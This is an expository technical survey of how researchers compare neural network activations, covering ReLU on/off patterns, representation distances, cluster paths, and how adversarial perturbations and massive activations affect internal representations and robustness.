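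Researchers commonly compare activations in three ways. On/off patterns show which ReLU units switched. Distances show how far a layer's representation moved. Cluster paths record only which group of similar activations an input falls into at each layer, so a person can read the result.

### On/off patterns

An example network has two inputs and three ReLU units. The units apply ReLU to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the network adds up their outputs. It classifies the input as "cat" if the sum is above 1.

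| Input | Sums before ReLU | Pattern | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 111 | 1.2 | cat |
| (0.5, 0.6) | 0.5, 0.6, −0.1 | 110 | 1.1 | cat |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 | 111 | 1.8 | cat |
| (0.45, 0.4) | 0.45, 0.4, 0.05 | 111 | 0.9 | dog |

The Hamming distance between two activation patterns is the number of units whose state differs. A changed pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for a changed answer. Mirroring the input (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.6) switches off the third unit, so the distance is 1, but the answer stays "cat". Moving the input from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.45, 0.4) changes the answer even though the distance is 0.

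The main advantage of on/off patterns is that they describe the network's calculation exactly. With pattern 111, the score is $x_1 + x_2 + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$. With pattern 110, it is $x_1 + x_2$. Switching a single unit changes the pattern's linear function in a simple way. If $A$ is the matrix that turns inputs into scores, switching unit $i$ gives

$$A' - A = \pm\, v_i\, w_i^{\top}$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of weights from the input to the unit, and $v_i$ is the vector of weights from the unit to the scores. In a deeper network, both also include the effect of the other layers. A matrix of this form has rank one, so it changes the scores only along $v_i$, whatever the input. At a Hamming distance of $k$, the change therefore has rank at most $k$.

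An unchanged activation pattern doesn't mean that the change was small. Moving from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) covers a distance of 0.5 and raises the score by half without switching any unit. Moving from (0.551, 0.549) to (0.549, 0.551) covers less than 0.003 but switches one unit. The score hardly changes when that unit switches, because the unit's sum is close to zero then.

A unit switches more easily when the input is closer to the border where the unit's sum is zero. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures this distance for every unit in every layer. For the third unit, the border is the line $x_1 = x_2$, and (0.6, 0.5) is 0.07 away from it. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both inputs switches the unit off about 24% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 almost never does. *ReLU Networks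 as Random Functions* (2025) derives exact probabilities of this kind for whole networks and gives a method for finding the most likely patterns without drawing random inputs.

When a network's borders are dense near the data, small input changes will often switch units on or off. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define a measure of this density and prove that it sets an upper limit on how much the network's output varies over the data, so few borders mean limited variation. The output can also vary little when there are many borders, since neighbouring regions can have nearly the same linear function.

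Hamming distance can also be misleading for inputs that are far apart. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches at most once along a straight line through input space, so the Hamming distance from the starting point never falls, but in a deeper network it can. For example, if two units apply ReLU to $x$ and $-x$, and a unit in the next layer adds their outputs and subtracts 1, then the input −2 gives pattern 011, the input 0.5 gives 100, and the input 2 gives 101. The Hamming distance from −2 is 3 at 0.5 but only 2 at the more distant input 2. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) and *The Space Between* (2025) study this folding, in which regions that are far apart in input space have similar patterns.

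Translation causes a more practical problem. Suppose a filter in a convolutional layer responds to the edge of the cat's ear and is on at 3 of 64 positions. If the cat moves, the filter may be on at 3 different positions, which makes the Hamming distance 6 even though the filter is responding to the same ear. For this reason, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) avoids using raw convolutional units to detect unusual inputs. It uses the fraction of positions at which each filter is on, which here is 3/64 before and after the move.

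### Proofs that use patterns

Verifiers must consider two cases for every ReLU unit, on and off, and an activation pattern picks one case for each unit. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses this to write the set of inputs with a given pattern as a list of linear constraints. The set is therefore a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) bases its proofs on the same fact. In the small network, pattern 111 holds wherever $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge 0$, apart from the borders. The score under this pattern is $2x_1$, so the pattern guarantees the answer "cat" when $x_1 > 0.5$, but not on its own.

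Real pictures of the same class rarely produce the same state in every unit, so a proof about one complete pattern covers few of them. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) fix only the units that behave consistently within a class. For example, they count how often each unit is on across the training pictures of handwritten 1s. With a threshold δ of 0.99, the pattern requires a unit to be on if it was on for at least 99% of those pictures, and off if it was on for at most 1%. All other units may take either state. A new picture follows the pattern only if it meets every requirement.

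Lowering δ adds requirements, so fewer pictures follow the pattern. The counts below are for the 10,000 MNIST test pictures, and the last two columns are totals over all ten digits.

| δ | 1s that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it | Pictures that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | 9,749 | 208 |
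| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 778 | 0 |

Geng and colleagues used Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, to prove that the network labels every possible input with the digit 1 pattern at δ = 0.99 as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test pictures of that digit, or 84%. Proofs about a small l-infinity neighbourhood of each training picture cover far less, because two pictures of the same digit differ by much more than 0.05, the largest perturbation size in the verification competition that the networks came from.

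Geng and colleagues suggest the pattern as a candidate definition of the digit 1. The proof only establishes how the network will classify inputs with this pattern, and no one has shown that all such inputs look like a 1 to a person. No other digit in the test pictures followed the pattern, which is reassuring, but those pictures are a tiny sample of the inputs the proof covers.

Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. No pattern existed at δ = 1, and the researchers combined looser requirements with a perturbation budget. For each of seven pictures that had already been successfully attacked, they tried to rule out one particular wrong label. With δ = 0.9, the verifier succeeded for six pictures at a budget of 0.012 and three at 0.12. These proofs cover only perturbed pictures that follow the pattern, which excludes the adversarial ones already found, so they do not make the network more robust.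 They are useful only if the system also checks whether each new picture follows the pattern and handles it differently when it does not.

Many of the required units may be unnecessary for the proof. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest set that is still sufficient. Dropping a requirement lets more inputs match the pattern, so the proof covers more images.

### Distances need a baseline

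On/off patterns ignore how strongly a unit responds, and they rely on ReLU units, which many current networks don't use. Distances between representations avoid both limitations. The most common are the l2 distance and the cosine distance. The cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it depends only on their directions.

The distance between two hidden representations is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the scale of the activations. In the small network, the representations of (0.6, 0.5) and its mirror image are (0.6, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.6, 0), which are 0.17 apart. Multiplying all the activations by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 would leave every score the same but increase the distance to 1.7. The distance to another cat gives a basis for comparison. The other cat, (0.9, 0.1), has the representation (0.9, 0.1, 0.8), which is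 0.86 away from the original, so the mirror image is about a fifth as far from the original as the other cat is. This ratio stays the same when the activations are multiplied by 10.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) gives an extreme example. The researchers trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then changed its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until a plot of them looked like two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same for the entire training set. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions with completely different representations, so distances measured in different networks can't be compared directly.

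Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, build the baseline into the measure itself. For one unit, they make a table with a row for each picture and a column for each transformation. The average variance within rows shows how much the transformations change the activation, and the average variance within columns shows how much it differs between pictures. Their measure divides the first by the second:

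$$\text{normalised variance} = \frac{\text{average variance across transformations of one picture}}{\text{average variance across pictures under one transformation}}$$

Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for an upright cat and 4 for the same cat rotated, and 8 and 10 for a dog in the same two orientations. The variance is 2 between orientations of the same animal and 18 between animals in the same orientation, so the ratio is 0.11. The ratio is 0 when rotation has no effect on the unit, and 1 when rotating a picture changes the activation as much as swapping it for another.

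The division is necessary because activations varied much more in fully connected layers than in convolutional layers, and much more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. However, it can produce an enormous ratio for a unit near the edge of a feature map, the grid of one filter's outputs. Such a unit may receive input only from the black background in every upright digit, so its activation hardly varies between pictures, but a translation may bring part of a digit into its view. Quiroga and colleagues prevent this by averaging both variances over the whole feature map before they divide.

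To check the measure, the researchers trained networks with increasing amounts of augmentation and tested them all under the widest range of transformations. Normalised variance fell as augmentation increased, mostly in the fully connected layers and only sometimes in the last convolutional layers. A 2009 measure, which counts how often a unit exceeds a threshold, often rated the augmented networks as less invariant. A rough measurement needs little data, since 24 pictures and 24 transformations gave a result within 10.6% of the value from 2,304 of each.

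*Same Answer, Different Representations* uses cosine distance in the final layer of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model, to compare each altered picture with its original. As a baseline, it also compares the altered picture with other pictures chosen at random.

| Change to the picture | Distance moved, as a share of the distance to an unrelated picture | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Circular shift | 4.1% | 6.2% |
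| Padding or cropping | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Scaling | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Scaling and padding | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Text naming a different answer | 77.7% | 19.2% |

The edits that moved the representation farther also changed more answers, so distance may help rank kinds of edit. But it poorly predicts how many answers will change. The text moved the representation nearly nine times as far as rotation did but changed only 1.6 times as many answers.

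Part of the distance behind the 77.7% figure may come from different wording, because the representations came from answers that the model wrote freely. When the researchers restricted the answer to the listed options, the average cosine distance under the text edit fell from 0.180 to 0.037. The movement also varied greatly between pictures, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

The average distance between random pictures is a lenient baseline for judging how far a change moves a classifier's activations, because most random pairs come from different classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, two cats are typically 0.10 apart, and a cat and a picture from another class are typically 0.40 apart. Two random pictures are 0.37 apart on average. If a rotation moves a cat by 0.05, that is 14% of the distance between random pictures but half the distance between two cats.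 The vision-language study also describes a comparison within categories as stricter. Testers should compare the movement with both the distance between cats and the distance to other classes. The first comparison shows whether the network still represents this particular cat, and the second shows how near it has come to a different answer.

### How a cluster path works

Distances give one number per layer but don't show what the representation has become more like. Kroeger and Bindschaedler, who introduced their method in *Cluster Paths* in 2025, replace each representation with the number of the nearest cluster. The procedure is as follows:

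1. Run a large set of training pictures through the finished network and record the representation of each picture in several layers.
2. In each layer, divide the representations into a fixed number of clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each cluster's centre at the average of its members.
3. Run a new picture through the network and find the nearest centre in each layer.
4. Write down the cluster numbers in order, for example 4→0→0→2.

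Path agreement is the share of examined layers in which an altered picture falls in the same cluster as its original. If $d_H$ is the number of layers that differ and $L$ is the number examined, then

$$\text{path agreement} = 1 - \frac{d_H}{L}$$

The paths 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2 agree in three of four layers, or 75%. The score for a dataset is the average over its pictures.

In the main experiment, a small convolutional network sorted celebrity photographs into five groups: bald, black hair, blond hair, brown hair and grey hair. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used four layers, from the convolutional output to the logits, and used 10,000 training pictures to form five clusters in each layer. Of the 625 possible paths through the clusters, only 131 occurred, and the 40 most common contained about 93% of the pictures.

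Only a few paths are common, so it is practical to look at the pictures on each one. Two paths for blond hair, 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2, differ only in the earliest layer. The pictures displayed for 4→0→0→2 were mostly of women with darker blond hair against warm backgrounds, and several were of women with brown hair that the network had labelled as blond. Those displayed for 3→0→0→2 showed platinum hair against black or white backgrounds, and none were mislabelled. A move from one path to the other would suggest that the network was responding to the background, which the distance alone would not show.

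The method needs little storage because it keeps only the cluster centres, and it works on large networks. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the researchers examined four layers with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters. Of the 800,000 possible paths through these clusters, 28,712 occurred among 150,000 images.

The paths leave out much detail. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a separate model to predict the hair-colour network's answers from the paths alone, and it was right 81% of the time with five clusters in the final layer and about 90% with fifteen. Two pictures on the same path can therefore receive different labels.

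### The hair-colour network under noise and movement

The researchers then altered 1,000 validation images. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of up to 0.10, path agreement stayed at 97% or more and accuracy at 99% or more. At σ = 0.25, path agreement was 90% and accuracy 93%. At σ = 0.50 and above, path agreement fell below 40% and accuracy to 73%.

They also rotated the images, shifted them by up to 5% of their width and height, and enlarged or shrank them by up to 10%. The standard errors are all below one point.

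| Change | Path agreement | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10° rotation | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Scaling | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| Translation | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Rotation and scaling | 87.2% | 93.7% |
| Rotation and translation | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| Translation and scaling | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| All three | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Translation caused most of the degradation, even though a 5% shift moves these 64-pixel pictures only about three pixels. Rotating a translated picture as well made almost no difference. The paper's text attributes the result of 78% agreement and 92% accuracy to a 10° rotation with maximum scaling, but its results table lists that result under translation and scaling without rotation.

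The reported accuracy most likely measures how often the network repeats the answer it gave for the unaltered picture, right or wrong. It is 100% for unaltered pictures, yet the network classified only 86.27% of the validation pictures and 87.15% of the test pictures correctly. The researchers may instead have used only pictures that the network originally classified correctly.

This matters for measuring accuracy. If 90.4% of answers stayed the same and about 86.3% were originally right, accuracy after all three changes could be between 76.7% and 95.9%, and at least 76.7% of the pictures would be answered correctly both before and after. If the 90.4% covered only pictures that were originally answered correctly, about 78% of all pictures would be answered correctly both times. Recording whether each answer was right before and after the changes would give the exact figures.

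### Whether a changed path warns of failure

Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that developers could use path agreement to detect a weakness before accuracy drops. Path changes were more common than changed answers. At σ = 0.25, 10% of layer assignments changed, so between 10% and 40% of the pictures had at least one change in their path, while about 7% of the answers changed. But frequent path changes are a useful warning only if they occur mainly in pictures the network is about to misclassify.

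Some changes in activations are harmless and even expected, because when the cat moves within the image, convolution moves the activations with it. Quiroga and colleagues distinguish this property, equivariance, from invariance, in which the activations stay the same. A network can be equivariant in its early layers and invariant only near its output, which fits their finding that augmentation mainly affected the later layers.

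The cluster paths start from an 8-by-8 grid of positions that the researchers flattened into one vector. K-means compares these vectors position by position, so an image can change cluster just because its content has moved. This may explain why translation lowered path agreement so much more than rotation.

The average over layers can't confirm this. Agreement of 77.4% over four layers means about 0.9 layers changed per picture on average. The earliest layer might have changed in 90% of the pictures and the others in none, or all four might have changed together in 23% of the pictures. The second case would be much more worrying. Separate figures for each layer would distinguish the two cases, as would averaging the filters' responses over all positions before clustering.

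The borders between clusters are also arbitrary. A representation close to a border can change cluster after a tiny movement, while one near the centre of a large cluster can move much farther and stay in it. Agreement also depends on the number of clusters. With one cluster per layer it is always 100%, and with thousands almost any change to the picture would lower it. The tester's choice of clusters therefore partly determines whether the path changes before the answer does.

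As with distances, it would help to have a baseline, here the typical agreement between different pictures of one class. If two different photographs of people with blond hair typically agree in 75% of layers, then 77% agreement between a photograph and its altered copy means the path has kept almost nothing specific to that photograph, whereas if they typically agree in 30%, it has kept a good deal. Kroeger and Bindschaedler compare path agreement with accuracy but not with this baseline.

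Path agreement is also limited in practice because measuring it requires both the original picture and the altered one. A developer has both after rotating a test picture, but not when a camera in use has tilted. With both pictures, the developer can also check whether the network's answer or confidence changed, without needing labels or access to the hidden layers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* tracks the gap in log-probability between the chosen answer and the next most likely one. A shrinking gap with an unchanged answer is a more direct sign than path agreement that an error may be near.

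The evidence for the warning is correlational, since path agreement and accuracy both fall as the changes get larger. A stronger test would follow individual pictures. A tester could take the pictures that the network still classifies correctly after a 5° rotation, separate those whose path changed from those whose path did not, and compare the two groups' error rates at 15°. The path adds useful information if pictures with changed paths fail more often than pictures with unchanged paths that the network classified with equal confidence. Otherwise, a developer can skip the clustering.

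An unchanged path doesn't prove that a network is safe either, since the path may depend on a shortcut, such as the texture the roadside detector used. In another experiment, Kroeger and Bindschaedler used pictures of cats and dogs with coloured patches on them, and the most common paths varied with the colour of the patch.

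## How adversarial perturbation changes internal representations

A barely visible adversarial perturbation can make the activations in a network's last layers almost match those for a picture of something else. Random noise of the same size rarely does this. Comparing their effects layer by layer shows where they start to differ and whether the size of the internal change is a usable measure of robustness.

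### How a small change grows

Let $\delta_0$ be the change to the picture and $\delta_l$ the resulting change to the activations in layer $l$. For a small change, each layer acts roughly like a matrix $J_l$, so the change at layer $L$ is

$$\delta_L \approx J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta_0$$

*On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) uses a linear approximation to analyse classifiers in general. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact until the perturbation switches a unit on or off. Each matrix in the approximation stretches changes in some directions and shrinks them in others.

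In a simplified network, five layers each handle 3,072 values, and each layer doubles any change along one direction and leaves perpendicular changes the same. If that direction is the same in every layer, a perturbation along it grows 32-fold. A random perturbation typically has about 1/3,072 of its squared length in that direction, so its total length grows by only about 15%. The amplified directions in real layers don't align this exactly, but an adversary who follows the gradient is looking for whatever alignment exists.

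*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) measures this growth in an image classifier, comparing adversarial perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with random noise of the same size. The changes caused by adversarial perturbations grew faster. In the network's third stage, the random changes shrank, while the adversarial ones rose sharply near the end. There, the adversarial changes were much more closely aligned with the direction that the next unit stretches most than they were elsewhere in the network. Random changes showed no such alignment.

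Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, divided the change in each layer of Inception-v3 by the size of the original activations:

$$E_l = \frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert}$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the representation of the original picture $x$ in layer $l$, and $x'$ is the altered picture. At the top layer, this ratio was much higher for adversarial pictures (averaged over 30) than for Gaussian noise.

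The same researchers trained denoisers, networks meant to remove a perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. One was trained to restore the original pixels. At a budget of 16/255, it cut the average distance from the clean picture by 62%, but accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8% because the remaining perturbation grew as it passed through the layers. Another was trained to restore the classifier's logits. It raised accuracy to 69.2%, although its pictures were farther from the originals in pixel values than the adversarial pictures were. These figures are not robust accuracies, because the attacks targeted classifiers without a denoiser, but they show that the direction of a perturbation can matter more than its size.

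Part of the rise in $E_l$ may come from dividing by the representation's length. A ReLU cannot increase the difference between two values, but it can shrink the rest of the representation. If two units have sums of 1 and −10, a change of 0.5 in the first is 5% of the vector's length before the ReLU and 50% after it. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) attributes the amplification to ReLU layers, which makes sense only for a relative measure. Random noise passes through the same ReLUs, so the gap between adversarial and random changes is better evidence than the growth of either. In that paper, measured sensitivity rose from layer to layer under attack but peaked at the third layer under Gaussian noise.

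These results suggest gradual growth, but an average can hide sudden jumps. If each picture has one large jump at a different layer, the average over 30 pictures still rises smoothly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares growth under attack with growth under harmless transformations, across 12 combinations of dataset and model. Attacks exceeded the harmless level much more often, and the largest jump often accounted for most of the total growth. Testers should therefore record the largest jump for each picture as well as the average curve.

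### Which routes adversarial inputs take

Early work tried to identify the channels and connections that lead a network to mislabel an adversarial input. In 2018, Wang and colleagues introduced critical data routing paths and used them to detect adversarial inputs. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) explains that the method multiplies each channel of a layer's output by a number called a control gate. It learns the gates separately for each picture by distillation, using the original network's output as the target. The gates show which channels matter for that picture.

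*Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) objects that learning the gates is slow, even for a single picture, and that the resulting path, with 1,152 numbers for AlexNet and 15,104 for ResNet-50, is hard to interpret. The paper instead proposes "effective paths", an idea borrowed from compilers, which record the instruction sequences a program runs most often. According to *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), an effective path contains the units and connections contributing positively to the prediction. A detector compares a new input's path with the usual path for its predicted class. Later work also included negative contributions. The cluster paths of 2025 need much less detail.

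*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how an expert traced by hand why a network had labelled an adversarial picture of a panda as a monkey. The expert followed the most active units backwards and concluded that the perturbation had first made the network detect a monkey's eye, which led it to detect a monkey's face. From some layer on, the picture's path through the network merged with those of real monkey pictures. This is one person's interpretation of one picture, but it illustrates how a small early error can grow into a large one.

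Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, found a similar effect on a much larger scale. They made 500,000 adversarial images, each aimed at one of the ten labels that the networks ranked least likely. One unit in VGG-16, a convolutional network, responded to birds' heads in ordinary images. Among adversarial images, it responded strongly to various objects that the network had mislabelled as birds, but not to actual birds that the network had labelled as something else.

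Dong and colleagues also measured how far the adversarial images had moved in the last convolutional layer. In AlexNet, they were on average 7% farther from images of their own class than those images were from each other. The average was 26% in VGG-16 and 34% in ResNet-18. Their distance from the target class was 20 to 27% less than the usual distance between the two classes, so they had moved towards the target class, but many were probably still some way from it. Targeting the least likely labels presumably required larger internal changes than an attack that accepts any wrong label.

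### Accuracy and displacement in 48 small networks

If adversarial perturbations grow inside a network, a defence might work by limiting that growth, and a small internal change might then indicate robustness. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne tested this idea in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 48 fully connected networks, each with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained three networks only on clean images and the other 45 on adversarial images, with three for each combination of three attacks and five perturbation budgets.

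FGSM, the l2 attack and the l-infinity attack each take a single step based on the gradient $g$. The l2 attack adds $\varepsilon\, g / \lVert g\rVert_2$ to the picture, and the l-infinity attack adds $\varepsilon\, g / \lVert g\rVert_\infty$. Unlike FGSM, these two attacks keep the relative sizes of the gradient's components.

FGSM and the l-infinity attack use the same l-infinity budgets, from 2/255 to 32/255. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget unless the pixel reaches black or white first. The l-infinity attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full budget and most others by much less. At the highest budget, the l2 norm of the applied change was 2.63 for FGSM and 0.64 for the l-infinity attack.

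The researchers passed 1,000 clean test pictures and their altered copies through each network. They then compressed the 64 activations of the last hidden layer to three coordinates and calculated three measures:

- Displacement is the average distance between a clean picture and its altered copy, divided by the median distance between two clean pictures.
- Neighbour recovery is the share of altered pictures whose original is among the ten nearest clean pictures.
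- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the similarity between clean and altered pictures with the similarity within each group. The researchers shuffled the groups 1,000 times to find out how often chance alone produced an equally large difference.

The networks trained on the l-infinity attack looked the least stable of the defended networks by these measures. At the highest budget, their displacement averaged 0.233 over the three attacks and their neighbour recovery averaged 0.30. Yet they had the smallest gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under the attack they had trained on. Ismalej and colleagues conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and representational stability.

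This reversal comes from comparing different tests. The gaps at the highest budget, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | Tested on l2 attack | Tested on l-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 85.6 | 80.1 | 38.0 |
| FGSM | 32.6 | 47.0 | 10.2 |
| l2 attack | 41.2 | 39.8 | 13.9 |
| l-infinity attack | 72.1 | 66.6 | 17.3 |

On every attack, the networks trained on the l-infinity attack had the largest gap between clean and attacked accuracy of the three defended groups, even when the test was the l-infinity attack itself. They seem best when each group is scored on its own attack, with a gap of 17.3 points against 32.6 and 39.8 for the other two, but the l-infinity attack is much weaker than the others. At a budget of 8/255, an undefended network lost only 5.5 points under it and 23.2 under FGSM. Under the l-infinity attack, the three defended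 groups had nearly equal accuracies of 74 to 76%, and their gaps differed partly because the FGSM-trained networks were less accurate on clean pictures.

When the networks faced the same attack, those with the smaller accuracy gap also had the smaller displacement. Under FGSM at the highest budget, the FGSM-trained networks had a gap of 32.6 points and a displacement of 0.206, while those trained on the l-infinity attack had a gap of 72.1 points and a displacement of 0.300. The two measures also agree when both are scored on the attack each network was trained on. The networks trained on the l-infinity attack then had a displacement of 0.133, lower than the 0.206 of the FGSM-trained networks. The 0.233 was higher because it included the two stronger attacks. Ismalej and colleagues note that the attacks differ in strength and suggest that future work match them by perturbation size.

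Displacement and accuracy still don't change in proportion. Under FGSM at the highest budget, training on the l-infinity attack reduced displacement by 28% compared with the undefended networks but reduced the accuracy gap by only 16%. Training on FGSM reduced displacement by 50% and the gap by 62%.

The three-coordinate compression also exaggerates the disruption. In the undefended networks, 87% of the pictures altered by FGSM at 16/255 had their original among their ten nearest neighbours when the researchers used all 64 activations, but only 25% did in the compressed version. The choice of attack affects maximum mean discrepancy too. At the "High" budget, shuffling matched the observed difference 22% of the time when networks trained on the l-infinity attack were tested on that attack, but only 0.3% of the time when they were tested on the l2 attack.

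The evidence comes from very small networks, one simple dataset and single-step attacks, so it doesn't establish whether displacement predicts robustness in large networks. Multi-step attacks could also change the rankings. A fair test would apply the same strong attack to every network and measure both displacement and robustness on the same altered images.

### Stable networks and noisy networks

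Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, studied much larger networks and found two different ways to resist small perturbations. They took 100 ImageNet pictures, made 50 adversarial versions of each with FGSM from random starting points, and followed the cloud of representations around each picture through the layers. The width of a cloud combines its radius $R$ with the number of dimensions $D$ that it spreads over:

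$$\text{width} = R\sqrt{D}$$

In an ordinary ResNet-50, the clouds widened from layer to layer at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images, their width stayed roughly constant, as expected if adversarial training works by preventing this growth. Many of the experiments were repeated with random perturbations and gave similar results, so cloud width measures how much a network spreads small changes in general, but not whether those changes lead to a wrong label.

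The other approach was to add noise. VOneResNet-50 begins with a fixed model of the monkey primary visual cortex whose responses vary randomly. Its clouds also grew wider, as in the undefended network, but it was less vulnerable to small perturbations. Because of the noise, even an unaltered picture produces a cloud of representations, with one point for each run. Dapello and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the clean cloud from the adversarial one at the noisy layer. For small perturbations the two clouds overlapped, so the later layers could hardly distinguish an adversarial picture from another noisy run of the clean one. The overlap decreased as the allowed perturbation grew.

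When a network is noisy, measuring how far an attack moves its internal representation requires another baseline, the distance between the representations from two runs on the same unaltered picture. If the attack moves the representation no farther than that, the later layers already receive changes of that size without an attack.

In CIFAR-10 networks, more noise also lowered clean accuracy, because it made each class's cloud of representations wider and harder to separate from the others. Speech networks that recognised 793 words were most robust at an intermediate level of noise. Some of the measured robustness could be gradient masking, since Dapello and colleagues averaged only eight gradients per step for the speech attacks. However, a speech network trained with noise was still more robust than an ordinary one when they turned the noise off for the test, so random gradients can't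 explain the whole benefit.

### Massive activations and distant borders

Some networks may resist small changes because few of their units are close to switching. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link this to massive activations, a handful of values in a representation that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from a representation $x$ to the border where the unit switches is

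$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

If a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and no bias, the representation (1, −0.5) is 0.2 from the border where the unit switches, so a perturbation of length 0.3 could switch it. If the first value is 100 instead of 1, the distance is 59.6. Every unit in the layer receives the same large value, so it can move the representation away from nearly all the borders at once. In networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the same can happen in later layers. Fahradyan and colleagues prove this for fully connected residual networks, provided the large value dominates the representation and no unit's weight on it is too small.

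Researchers counted how many borders crossed a small neighbourhood of each input, summed across all layers. Late in training, often long after ordinary accuracy had stopped improving, massive activations appeared, the borders moved away from the data and accuracy under attack rose. This happened in several kinds of network, including ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, vision transformers and language models. For the language models, the attacks changed the token embeddings instead of the text.

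Things that happen together during training need not cause each other, so the researchers also set the largest activations to zero in finished networks:

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack | Borders nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | 4 at random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
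| GPT trained on Shakespeare | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | 4 at random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |

This is good evidence that massive activations keep borders, where a unit switches, away from the data, but weaker evidence that they cause robustness. Removing them also badly damaged ordinary accuracy, especially in the language model, and a damaged network may change its answers more easily for other reasons. Having few borders also isn't enough to make a network robust. The linear cat-and-dog classifier has none, yet an adversary can change its answer with about half of an 8/255 budget, because a network that is linear around a picture can still respond steeply to changes in some directions.

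Massive activations can also make cosine distance understate how much a representation has changed. Suppose one activation is 1,000 and 100 others are each 1 or −1. Reversing the sign of all 100 gives a cosine distance of only 0.0002, because the large value dominates both vectors. If those 100 activations carry the information about the label, the network's prediction may change even though the distance is close to zero. Measuring the distance again without the largest activation would reveal the change.

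### Imitating another picture's representation

A detector might accept a picture only if its representation looks like those of ordinary pictures. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed that an adversary can aim for exactly such a representation. The attack starts with a source picture, such as a cat, and a guide picture of something else, such as a bus. It then searches for a small change to the cat that makes its representation as close as possible to that of the bus:

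$$\min_{x'} \lVert \phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_{\text{guide}})\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x_{\text{source}}\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the representation in layer $k$. The search does not use labels. When it used the second-to-last layer of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, with a budget of 10/255, the altered images received the guide's label in 95 of 100 cases and never the source's. In several other networks, they received the guide's label in 97 to 100% of cases.

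The altered pictures' internal representations closely matched those of their guides. In CaffeNet, the altered picture and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training pictures in 71% of cases, and shared at least two in 95%. Only 8% of altered pictures had representations closer to their source's than is typical for two pictures of the source's class.

Sabour and colleagues also checked whether these representations were unusual in less obvious ways. They fitted a statistical model to 15 of the guide's neighbours and measured how well it described the altered picture. They then compared the directions from the altered picture to those neighbours with the directions from the guide to them. On both tests, the altered pictures looked much like real pictures from the same neighbourhood, so a normal-looking representation in one late layer doesn't prove that the input is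 normal.

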